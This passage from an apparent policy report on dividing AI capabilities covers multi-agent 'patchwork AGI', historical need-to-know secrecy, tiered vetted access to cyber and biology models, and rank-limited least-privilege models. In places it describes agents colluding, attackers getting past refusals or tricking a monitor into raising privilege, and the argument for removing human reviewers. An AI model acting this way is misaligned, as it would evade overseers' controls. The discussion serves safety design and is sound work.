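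For example, four AI agents together can produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyze trends. Agent A then combines the results.

A network could become more general gradually, as people add agents with new skills, or suddenly, if someone introduces a better orchestrator that makes fuller use of the existing agents. A safety plan that tests only the specialists would miss the sudden change, because their individual abilities would stay the same.

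Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork of AI agents might not need a central orchestrator. Agents could find others with the skills they lack and ask for help or pay for it. Shared communication standards make this easier. The planning would then be spread over many agents, with no management service to inspect or switch off. A network might also hire people for specialized or physical tasks. They would still count such a network as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the AI agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

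They expect AI agents to coordinate more easily than people do, partly because many of them may be copies of the same model. This would make a network more capable, but Drexler says that similarity also makes collusion easier. A market of thousands of seemingly independent services could be far less diverse than he wants.

Such a network need not have a single goal to cause harm. Tomašev and colleagues cite Hammond and colleagues (2025) on agents that collude or fail to coordinate, and compare groups of agents to corporations, which can act in ways no member could alone and may have different aims from their members. This is a reason not to rely too much on Drexler's point that a collection of agents need not behave like a single agent.

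It might be hard to notice when a patchwork of narrow services has become generally capable, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how often new combinations produce new abilities, and whether some agents form stable groups that exchange a lot of information. They report no experiments, and their proposal concerns large future networks.

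To reduce the risk, they propose several layers of protection, including safeguards on each agent, monitoring, regulation, and rules for the markets in which agents trade. The markets would run separately from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information only through approved channels, and people would check their outputs before these affected the real world. This would restore the human checks that the agency in the cancer project had a reason to drop.

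## What need-to-know rules achieved in secret work

Governments divided secrets among people long before anyone proposed dividing capabilities among AI models. Need-to-know rules let a large organization build a weapon or read an enemy's messages while each member learned only a small part of the secret. Historians and official inquiries have studied several of these efforts closely, and their findings offer some evidence about how such divisions fail and what drawbacks they have.

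### Clearances, compartments and need-to-know

A clearance is an official judgment that a person can be trusted with secrets up to a certain level. The levels in the United States are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A compartment is a group of secrets on one subject, such as a particular spy satellite, with its own list of approved readers. Under the need-to-know rule, people receive only the secret information their work requires. An analyst who studies submarines may have a Top Secret clearance and still have no right to read about the satellite.

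A computer can enforce the first two rules. It stores a level and a set of compartments for each person and each document, and it opens a document only if

level(person) ≥ level(document) and compartments(document) ⊆ compartments(person).

The second condition means the person has access to every compartment the document belongs to. Need-to-know is harder to automate because someone has to decide what a job requires, usually before the work begins.

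The United States applied all three rules to uranium research from 1940. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the committee that took over the research that June required its subcommittees to keep information in strict compartments, classify sensitive material and get clearances for all employees.

### Groves's policy and the exception at Los Alamos

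In September 1942, General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In his memoir, which the blog Isegoria quoted in 2025, he wrote that each member "thoroughly understood his part in our total effort — that, and nothing more." Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum.

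Many scientists disliked the policy because they were used to exchanging ideas freely. The physicist Richard Feynman saw the benefit of such exchanges when his group at Princeton sent him to Chicago to learn about the bomb. He asked each research team there to explain its problem. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman says that one team had worked on a problem for three months and solved it within half an hour of a suggestion from him.

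J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, insisted on weekly meetings where its scientists could discuss one another's work. This made Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, a large exception to Groves's policy. Senior scientists there could talk fairly freely, but only on the site.

The Manhattan Project's need-to-know rules worked well against Germany and Japan, the enemies they were mainly meant for. Project leaders assumed that both countries would eventually find out about the work, but neither is known to have learned how to build the bomb. This success wasn't due to the rules alone, because the project also had censors, guards and its own counterintelligence force with 11 branch offices.

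The Manhattan Project still had leaks, and its official history counts more than 1,500 leak investigations, as cited in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014). Most of the leaks that investigators traced came from carelessness or ignorance, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. The total is a poor measure of the damage, since a project that investigates every careless remark will record more leaks than one that ignores them.

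### Spies inside the compartment

The Soviet Union learned far more than Germany or Japan because some of its sources worked at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, worked on separating uranium in New York before moving to Los Alamos in 1944 to work on the theory of the bomb. These jobs gave him legitimate access to two major parts of the project, and he passed on secrets from both.

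Theodore Hall, a physicist who was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos, separately gave the Soviet Union information about the bomb's design. With two independent sources, Soviet scientists could check one against the other. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb.

A third spy at Los Alamos, David Greenglass, knew much less. He was an Army machinist who made parts for experiments, and he could supply little more than rough sketches and descriptions. The difference between him and Fuchs is some of the best evidence that compartments limit what one breach reveals. It also shows that the limit depends on the spy's job, because physicists had to understand the design to do their work.

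Clearances didn't stop Fuchs, partly because the Americans relied on British assurances about him. Groves also accepted known risks. Security officers distrusted Oppenheimer, the person who most needed to see the whole design, and in June 1943 a counterintelligence officer reported that he might still have connections to the Communist Party. Groves ordered his clearance anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project." There is no good evidence that Oppenheimer spied, and the project might have been slower without him.

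After the war, Frederic de Hoffmann accidentally undid much of the separation at Los Alamos. He was deciding which documents to declassify and got tired of walking to the library, where armed guards protected a vault, so he had every document copied and kept the copies in nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman, who picked locks as a hobby, guessed that a scientist might use a mathematical constant as a combination. He opened one cabinet with the first digits of e, and the same combination opened all the others.

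### What the staff at Oak Ridge didn't know

Need-to-know rules also caused a safety problem. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the kind of uranium the bomb required. Most workers there didn't know what the plant was for. Senior people knew what they were separating but little about how the bomb worked, because the Army wanted to keep that information at Los Alamos.

The plant kept mismeasuring its uranium. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going there to find out why, and saw workers moving a large container of uranium solution. They told him they planned to handle the purified material the same way. Segrè realized that this could start a nuclear reaction and release deadly radiation.

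The Army had considered the danger, but only for the amount of uranium in a bomb, which it thought would never be in the plant at one time. It didn't know that a much smaller amount is dangerous in water. When Feynman inspected the plant, he found another problem that Segrè had missed. Workers had stored many boxes of uranium on each side of a wall between two rooms, so someone checking each room separately could overlook the combined amount.

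An officer told Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that they couldn't follow the rules reliably without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant otherwise. The colonel in charge thought for five minutes and agreed. After Feynman's explanation, the staff set up groups to make their own calculations, and engineers redesigned the plant.

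Feynman had a similar experience at Los Alamos with young soldiers who ran calculating machines. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they had finished only three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the project. The soldiers then worked at night, invented faster methods, and finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate.

Secrecy was probably only one reason for the slow start. Feynman had also replaced a supervisor who was neglecting the work, and the group began running several problems at once. Both stories are Feynman's own recollections, and he enjoyed telling stories, so the details may not be exact. But both suggest that staff who don't know the purpose of their work can't easily spot its dangers or improve how they do it.

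### Intelligence that nobody combined

Need-to-know rules are especially hard for intelligence agencies, because their job is to combine information from many sources. At Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German codes, the security officer told new staff that secrets they did not need were "an unnecessary burden." Managers discouraged them from discussing their work with other sections. SIGINT Historian (2022) argues that these restrictions didn't suit the way such an organization needs to work. Still, in 1952 a British official told the board overseeing signals intelligence that only the strictest security had won the war.

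Secrecy can also keep facts from the people who make decisions. *Security Classification of Information* gives the 1960 US presidential election as a possible example. John F. Kennedy's campaign said that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Secret flights over Soviet territory had produced evidence against this claim, but his opponent couldn't reveal it. Kennedy won narrowly, though many other things could have changed such a close result.

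The best-known criticism of need-to-know followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government, found that agencies had failed to combine the information they held. In January 2000, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers. Other agencies could have asked for it, but none did. In other cases, an agency sent information only through a restricted channel or refused requests to share it.

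The Commission's main objection was that need-to-know depends on predicting who will need a piece of information. An analyst can't request a clue without knowing it exists, and the agency that has it may not realize why it is important. Incentives made this worse, because officials could be punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little.

The Commission wrote with hindsight. In early 2000, the facts about al Hazmi were a tiny part of what the government knew, and more sharing wouldn't have guaranteed that anyone noticed them. The Commission proposed ways to make useful clues easier to find without revealing every secret. Agencies would separate a report's contents from its sources and methods, so that more people could read the contents. They would make their databases searchable by other agencies, control access to each piece of data, and record who had looked at what.

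Congress passed a law in 2004 that created a director of national intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center. The law also required agencies to build what became the Information Sharing Environment, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

### Manning and Snowden

Wider sharing after 2001 increased what one insider could take. The State Department made many of its diplomatic cables available on a Defense Department network. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had the clearance and a legitimate account, so she could read cables about countries that had nothing to do with her work. In 2010 she gave the website WikiLeaks about 250,000 cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports. None of the cables was Top Secret, and she could not access material in tighter compartments. The State Department cut its cable database off from the network after the leak.

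Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 had a different cause. He worked for companies that maintained computer systems for the NSA, and administrators often need broad access to do that work. He copied a large number of secret documents and gave many to journalists. The NSA responded by requiring two people to be present for certain sensitive actions, a rule that resembles the two-key lock in Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege. It also planned to replace most of its administrators with automated systems.

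Tighter need-to-know rules for analysts would have limited Manning's leak. They would have limited Snowden's much less, because he was a systems administrator, and an administrator may be able to reach files that no analyst could open.

### How harmless items add up to a secret

Compartments protect the secrets that officials recognize, but an outsider may be able to work out a secret from facts nobody thought to protect. Intelligence agencies call this the mosaic theory. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, describes it as the principle that items of little or no use separately can become significant when combined.

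Feynman provided a small example when he left Princeton for Los Alamos. The project had told its scientists not to buy their train tickets at the small Princeton station, where the clerk might notice them all going to Albuquerque. Feynman assumed everyone else would obey, so he bought his ticket there. The clerk had been handling crates addressed to Albuquerque for weeks, and immediately concluded that the crates were for Feynman. Together, the crates and the ticket connected the Princeton physicists with a project in New Mexico, though each revealed little separately.

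In another passage of his memoir that Isegoria quotes, Groves says that intelligence organizations learn much of what they know by piecing together published information. He therefore tried to keep out of print anything that might draw attention to the project, even if it revealed no secret. But missing information can also be a clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly suspected secret weapons research.

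US agencies use the mosaic theory in court to withhold documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act. They argue that a document that is harmless on its own could reveal something sensitive to an enemy who combines it with other information. A judge who can't see the other information has little basis for disagreeing, and an agency can make the same argument about almost any document. Pozen accepts the theory as essentially valid but argues that agencies have applied it in ways nobody can disprove, and he wants judges to examine such claims more closely. Jaffer's *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) similarly distinguishes the theory as a fact about the world, which is uncontroversial, from its use as an argument.

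AI developers would face the same difficulty if they used the mosaic theory to decide what to teach their models. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bioengineering implies that almost any fact about biology could contribute to a harmful project, so developers couldn't use the theory alone to determine how much to withhold.

### A formula for secrecy and coordination

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, model the trade-off behind these cases. In their model, contacts between members help a secret group coordinate, but they also let an investigator who finds one member find others. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) sets out the formulas. For a network g of n people, the ease of communication is

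I(g) = n(n − 1) / Σ ℓ_ij

Here ℓ_ij is the number of steps a message takes from person i to person j by the shortest route, and the sum covers every pair in both directions. If everyone can talk to everyone directly, I is 1. Secrecy is

S(g) = Σ α_i u_i

where α_i is the probability that person i is the one an investigator finds, and u_i is the fraction of the group that then stays hidden. In the simplest version, everyone is equally likely to be found, so α_i is 1/n. Each contact of that person is then exposed with probability p. If person i has d_i contacts,

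u_i = (n − 1 − p d_i) / n

The best network is the one with the highest product, μ(g) = S(g) × I(g).

In a five-person star, one coordinator talks to the other four, who never talk to one another. The four pairs that include the coordinator are one step apart, and the other six are two steps apart. That makes 16 steps, or 32 in both directions, so I is 20/32, or 0.625. In a fully connected group, I is 1.

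Suppose p is 1, so finding one person exposes all their contacts. In the fully connected group, finding anyone exposes everyone, so S is 0. In the star, finding the coordinator also exposes everyone, but finding one of the others exposes only that person and the coordinator, leaving three of the five hidden. The average is (0 + 4 × 0.6)/5, so S is 0.48. The table shows the results for three values of p.

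| Probability p that a contact is exposed | Star: secrecy S | Star: score μ | Fully connected: secrecy S | Fully connected: score μ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

For five people, the star scores 0.5 − 0.2p and the fully connected group scores 0.8 − 0.8p. The scores are equal at p = 0.5, as they are for any group of more than two. The members should all talk to each other when contacts are unlikely to give each other away, and communicate through one coordinator when they are likely to.

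The star looks safer here than it often is, because the model assumes the coordinator is as likely to be found as anyone else. In another version, people with more contacts are easier to find, and finding them exposes all their contacts. The star then scores about 0.23, compared with about 0.27 for a ring, in which each person talks to two neighbors. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers found that reinforced rings and wheels did best in this version.

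The answer also depends on how much weight the group gives to secrecy. Everton and Cunningham explain in *Dark Network Resilience in a Hostile Environment* that researchers disagree about what real groups do. Some think a strong desire for secrecy leads to sparse, decentralized networks, while others think it leads to dense, centralized ones. The model counts exposed people rather than exposed knowledge, so it would treat the loss of Fuchs and the loss of Greenglass as equal if they had the same number of contacts.

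### How models differ from staff

The star resembles a system in which an orchestrator sends tasks to narrow models that never communicate directly. If the comparison holds, the orchestrator needs the strongest protection, since an attacker who controls it can reach every model. A user with access to every model or an administrator who can copy all their weights is in a similar position. This is an inference from the history and the formula. Experiments have shown that people can combine separate models for harmful work, but nobody has tested whether AI compartments fail most often at the people and systems that connect them.

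Theft is probably worse with models. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union knowledge, but the Soviets still needed scientists, factories and four more years to build a bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights gets a working copy of its skills, can run many copies at once, and doesn't have to train anyone to use the knowledge. One breach of an AI compartment would therefore probably expose everything in it, whereas a spy could pass on only what he understood or could copy.

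Models are also much easier to combine than agencies. Before September 11, someone had to suspect that another agency held a useful fact, find the right office and ask. An orchestrator can send the same question to a hundred models and compare their answers in seconds. Dividing knowledge among models may therefore disrupt ordinary work less than dividing it among agencies did, but it may also give less protection against a user who has access to all the models. Both conclusions are inferences that depend on how much information the orchestrator can get from each model.

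Secret work relies on punishment too. *Secrecy*, a history of the American system, quotes the sociologist Edward Shils, who defined secrecy as the compulsory withholding of knowledge, backed by "the prospect of sanctions for disclosure." The threat of prison gives an analyst a reason to refuse a colleague's suspicious request, but it doesn't deter a model, so it has to apply to the model's users. If the model is closed, its developer can record every request, much as the 9/11 Commission wanted agencies to do.

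Groves could move Fuchs out of the New York group but couldn't remove what Fuchs had learned there. An AI developer can train a new model without a subject, and in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments such models were slow to learn it afterward. So a compartment could be stronger in an AI system than in any government office, provided the model can't easily work out the missing knowledge from everything else it has learned. A physicist at Oak Ridge might have guessed the plant's purpose from general physics, and a capable model might fill gaps in the same way.

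Oak Ridge also suggests that removing knowledge can be dangerous. A narrow model that designs part of a chemical plant might not recognize a hazard outside its subject, and several such models could each approve a part while missing a danger in the whole plant. This inference is also untested, but researchers could test it by giving a general model and a group of narrow models the same design with a hidden hazard, and counting how often each notices it.

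## Giving different users different capabilities

Some AI developers now give the public one version of a model and vetted users another with fewer restrictions. This is the form of compartmentalization already in wide use, but both versions usually have the same capability in their weights and differ only in who is permitted to use it.

### What the public version withholds

Anthropic offers its most capable model as Claude Fable, which anyone can use, and as Claude Mythos, which only vetted customers can use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current versions share the same underlying model, and Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas.

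Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes how this worked in the previous version. Users could ask Fable to look for security flaws in software, but not to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The safeguards passed requests for exploits to Anthropic's Opus models, along with requests for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) and questions about life sciences research and development. For the version before that, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* lists virology, toxicology and molecular design among the redirected subjects, and says Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

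The effect shows up in scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test for coding agents. The same model scored 55.8% as Fable 5.1 and 60.9% as Mythos 5.1. Fable scored lower because its safeguards passed some of the tasks to an older Opus model.

OpenAI gives some vetted users a model with extra training. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue provides the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual filters. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further to do security work and to refuse less of it. On a set of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits, Sol completed 1.5% with its filters and 2.0% without them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. So Sol's own refusals blocked most of these requests, and removing the filters made little difference.

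The extra training also added some skill, but probably not much. Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at finding and reporting flaws, and on the standard version of one exploit-development test. A user who got past Sol's refusals would therefore have had most of the capability that OpenAI reserved for approved customers.

Newer models make those refusals more important. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the company's next general model, Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI protects the public version with trained refusals, software that checks for misuse, and later investigation of suspicious accounts. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*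 (2026) reports that a security-tuned version of Astra went first to selected Daybreak Red customers in November.

Google DeepMind's safety plan includes vetted access too.

### Who qualifies

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target review time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
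| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and evidence of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. All three tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and several other kinds of attack.

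Both companies have separate programs for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for organizations whose proposed research fits their mission, such as developing vaccines or diagnostic tests. They must have controls against misuse by their own staff and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. This program covers OpenAI's ordinary models, while GPT-Rosalind, a model for advanced life sciences research, requires a separate application. OpenAI's earlier *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gave approved institutions more detailed answers on subjects with both helpful and harmful uses, but still blocked answers about making weapons. Anthropic developed its life sciences program with the US government and at first opened Mythos 5.1 only to US organizations.

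### The case for favoring defenders

Developers often decide who gets a capability based on how much harm it could do. Supporters of differential access in cybersecurity want them to also consider which defenders could use it safely and whom those defenders protect. They argue that withholding a capability from everyone can make attacks more likely to succeed. Attackers can still use a slightly less advanced open-weight model, steal a better one, or, if they work for a government, build their own, while defenders who follow the rules would be left without comparable tools.

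This approach gives developers three options:

- **Promote access.** For capabilities with little risk, the developer opens the model to everyone and may pay or train important defenders to use it.
- **Manage access.** For riskier capabilities, the developer checks who the users are and limits what each can do. It gives priority to defenders whose work protects many others, such as software suppliers.
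- **Deny by default.** For the most dangerous capabilities, only a few defenders get access. In an extreme case, a government could run the model itself and test other organizations' defenses for them, so that nobody else uses it directly.

The choice also depends on how good the defender's security is. Many people rely on a power company, but if its security is poor, giving it a model that writes exploits could help whoever breaks into its network. The company might do better to hire a security firm that has access to the model.

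Developers have chosen different options. In April 2026, Anthropic was giving only about 40 organizations access to its Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was offering its tools to a wider group of verified users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic later extended its program to about 150 more organizations before opening the current tiers.

Restricted models have already helped defenders. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity, and that Mozilla soon began releasing fixes. This is good evidence that defenders benefit from access, but weaker evidence for restricting access, because it doesn't show how many of those flaws attackers would have found with the same model.

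### A million applicants

If malicious applicants are rare, even accurate vetting turns away many more honest people than malicious ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people apply for a restricted model and 100 of them plan to misuse it. If vetting stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the others, it turns away 90 malicious people and about 50,000 honest ones.

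| Applicants | Admitted | Refused | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 949,905 | 49,995 | 999,900 |

The developer turns away about 556 legitimate applicants for every malicious one it stops, so a refused applicant is still very unlikely to be malicious. But vetting does reduce the proportion of malicious users, from one in 10,000 applicants to about one in 95,000 people with access.

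The result changes a lot if refused applicants can reapply, as Anthropic allows after seven days. If everyone refused in the example applied once more and the second decision were independent of the first, only about 2,500 legitimate applicants would remain without access, but 19 malicious users would have it instead of 10. After seven attempts, 52 of the 100 malicious users would probably have access. In practice the decisions wouldn't be independent, because the developer can compare a new application with the old one. An attacker would have to reapply under a different identity, so checking documents matters even if it reveals nothing about a person's intentions.

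Tiers let a developer accept more vetting errors for capabilities that do less harm when misused. Letting ten malicious users analyze malicious software would make little difference to the number of attacks, but giving them detailed help with a biological weapon might be unacceptable. The developer would then have to vet more strictly or keep that capability out of the model.

### What happens after approval

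*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes safeguards for AI tools in biology based on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. Banks verify customers when they open an account and then watch for unusual transactions. Similarly, a developer would verify researchers, screen the biological sequences a model produces, and look for activity that doesn't match the research they declared. Monitoring is necessary because someone can pass an identity check honestly and gradually misuse the model later, but the developer can't tell who is responsible without the identity check.

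Monitoring has to cover more than single requests. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who hid their location and the purpose of their work, and whose individual requests could look legitimate. Dividing a project among several accounts or models creates the same difficulty. Anthropic normally requires members of its cyber program to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, which is a real drawback for companies with confidential code.

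Monitoring also produces false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the legitimate users in the example each month, someone would have to investigate about 9,500 accounts to find at most ten malicious ones.

Attackers can avoid applying for access by taking over an approved account. Suppose each user has a 1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year, independently of the others. With 75 users, the chance that at least one account is taken over is 1 − 0.99⁷⁵, or about 53%. With 25 users, it is about 22%. This is a good reason for the limits on Anthropic's higher tiers. To better protect accounts, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 2026, and Anthropic requires background checks and organization-controlled devices for its two higher tiers.

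### Limiting the computation behind each answer

Vetting gives a user the same access for every request, even though most requests don't need it. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, propose adjusting access each time by limiting the computation a model can do. They call the result a least-privilege language model. It has three parts:

1. A monitor collects information about the request, such as the wording of the prompt and signs of risk.
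2. An allocator uses this information, and possibly the user's role, to choose a privilege setting, g.
3. An enforcer limits the network's internal computation to that setting.

The enforcer relies on the fact that much of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights. Rauba and colleagues approximate each table they want to control by a sum of simpler tables, and let the network use only the first g of them:

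W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Here each b is a column of numbers, each a is a row, and multiplying them gives a table. The number of terms limits the table's rank, which is how many independent directions its output can vary in.

For example, suppose the full table has two terms and turns the list (x, y) into (3x, 2y). With both terms (g = 2), the input (1, 1) gives (3, 2). With only the first term (g = 1), it gives (3, 0), and the second number is zero for any x and y. In a real model, a lower setting similarly prevents some internal computations, whatever the user writes.

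A model trained only with all its terms could become unreliable when some are removed, so Rauba and colleagues train it at both the full setting and a randomly chosen lower one in every step. The allocator is meant to keep the average setting as low as possible while still meeting a required level of performance, so that high settings can be saved for difficult requests.

In experiments on several language models, the researchers could suppress chosen capabilities with limited damage to others. This selectivity matters because a lower rank doesn't by itself target a subject. It could make a model worse at both arithmetic and virology, which would be of little use to the developer.

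The method gives stronger protection than a refusal while the setting stays low, but an attacker may be able to trick the monitor into raising the setting. It also removes nothing permanently, so the developer, or anyone who steals the weights, can restore the full model by changing one number. Roland and colleagues instead trained removable modules. If a developer deletes one from a copy of the model, someone who steals that copy doesn't get the module.

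Every system that serves different users from the same full set of weights is vulnerable to theft. Someone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos, without the safeguards, identity checks or monitoring. People can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. Anthropic reports that people use thousands of fake accounts to collect a model's answers and train another model on them. Tiers help a little against this kind of copying, because users with public accounts get fewer answers on restricted subjects.

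### Small defenders and independent researchers

Vetting favors organizations that already have certificates, security staff and a public record. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have none of these. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that even many established defenders were facing high refusal rates across leading models, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately wanted.

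Developers have tried to reduce this burden by making safeguards more precise, which helps users who never apply for special access. Anthropic expected cyber safeguards to interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5.

Developers can also deliver a model's results without giving access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when users can direct a model themselves. The company's security product therefore runs Mythos in the background, scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask Mythos for an exploit. This may be better than direct access for a small company that only wants to fix its software, because the company doesn't need an expert to run the model. It is much less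 useful to an independent researcher who wants to study a new kind of attack.

Cost is another barrier. Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits for work on open-source security, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for those who protect essential services. Such programs can make access affordable, but the developers still decide who receives it.

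### Who decides

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep broad power to restrict access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Under its terms for biology, OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety or security. A laboratory could build its work around a model and then lose access because of a false alarm. It could ask for another review, but the company that made the mistake would conduct it.

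Governments can also restrict access. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reports that the Trump administration blocked exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for weeks over cybersecurity concerns. When it lifted the ban, Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved US organizations. A hospital network in another country could have met every security requirement and still been unable to get Mythos 5. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers whether someone could compel an organization to share its access, and takes more care with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are sensible precautions, but they mean an applicant's country and customers can count against it even if its conduct is good.

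Developers also have commercial interests in these decisions. Anthropic sells a security product that runs on Mythos, and it decides which other security companies may build products on the same model. It works with several of them, and nothing suggests that it has refused a competitor to protect its own sales. But an outside body would be better placed to judge such a refusal, and published reasons would make unfair treatment easier to notice.

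The best reply to these objections is that somebody has to decide who gets access. Releasing everything would also give attackers access, and if a capability is removed from the public model, someone must still decide who may use the version that has it. The company's power may also be temporary, because open-weight models may match its restricted cyber capabilities within a year. Until then, though, the company decides which defenders can prepare, and it makes that choice again with each new model.

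## Why performance and cost favor general models

Anyone who divides capabilities among narrow models has to compete for customers with general models, which usually cost less to develop for each use and often perform better even at the narrow model's own task. Small models tuned for one task can still be cheaper, but most of them began as general models and keep much of what they learned in pretraining.

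### One training run, many uses

A developer pays the large cost of training a leading model before the model has any customers. If training costs $500 million and the model answers 10 billion queries, the training cost is 5 cents per query. If it answers a trillion, the cost falls to a twentieth of a cent. This economy of scale favors general models, because a model that serves lawyers, programmers and nurses reaches a trillion queries sooner than one that serves only nurses.

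General models also benefit from economies of scope, meaning that making several products together costs less than making them separately. A legal assistant and a medical assistant both have to follow instructions, read tables and notice contradictions. A general model learns these skills once and uses them in both jobs. The parity experiments suggested that broad training may even be necessary for some narrow skills.

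The savings continue after training. A company with ten models has to test, update and secure all ten. It also needs enough chips to run each one at its busiest hour. With one general model, the company can share chips among all its users, including groups such as lawyers and nurses whose busiest hours probably differ.

Finally, many tasks cross domains. A hospital that wants to know whether an insurer must pay for a new drug has to draw on medicine, law and arithmetic. With specialized models, someone has to divide the question and send each part to the right model. If each part independently has a 95% chance of reaching the right model, the chance that all parts of a four-part task do is only 81%.

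### What changed after Drexler's forecast

Many readers of Drexler's 2019 report on AI services imagined that developers would train a separate system for each job, with only as much computation as the job required. That was plausible when training was cheap. Since then, developers have mostly trained general models, called foundation models, that they or others can adapt to particular jobs with relatively little further training.

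Suppose automating each of 100 jobs from scratch costs $1 billion. Companies would automate the most profitable job first and might take decades to reach the last. Now suppose a foundation model costs $900 million and adapting it to each job costs $10 million. Automating the first job would cost $910 million, but automating all 100 would cost $1.9 billion instead of $100 billion. Automation could then arrive much more suddenly than Drexler's readers expected.

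Only a few companies can afford to train the best foundation models, which makes the industry easier to regulate. But a flaw in one of these models may reappear in hundreds of services built on it, and those services are less independent of one another than Drexler wanted them to be.

Developers still have reason to specialize some models, because a large general model is expensive to run. They may compress one for a job such as translation, where a smaller model is good enough. Compression would make less sense for a model that runs a company, which takes nearly every skill. Drexler was also right to expect many AI services instead of one unified system, although the services have more in common than his readers imagined.

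### Why tools tend to become agents

Similar pressure affects how independently AI systems work. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Such a tool calculates the best action and shows it to a person, whereas an agent also carries it out. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents because agents are faster and more intelligent.

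The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law. If a person's review takes up a fraction h of the total time, and AI makes everything else k times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

times faster. If review takes half the time, even infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. The better the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the reviewer. The reviewer may also stop being useful. In chess tournaments where people played with computer help, Gwern dates to about 2007 the point when more and more games turned on human mistakes.

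Gwern argues that an agent can be more intelligent than a tool because it can choose what data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to try next. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent has learned when not to act.

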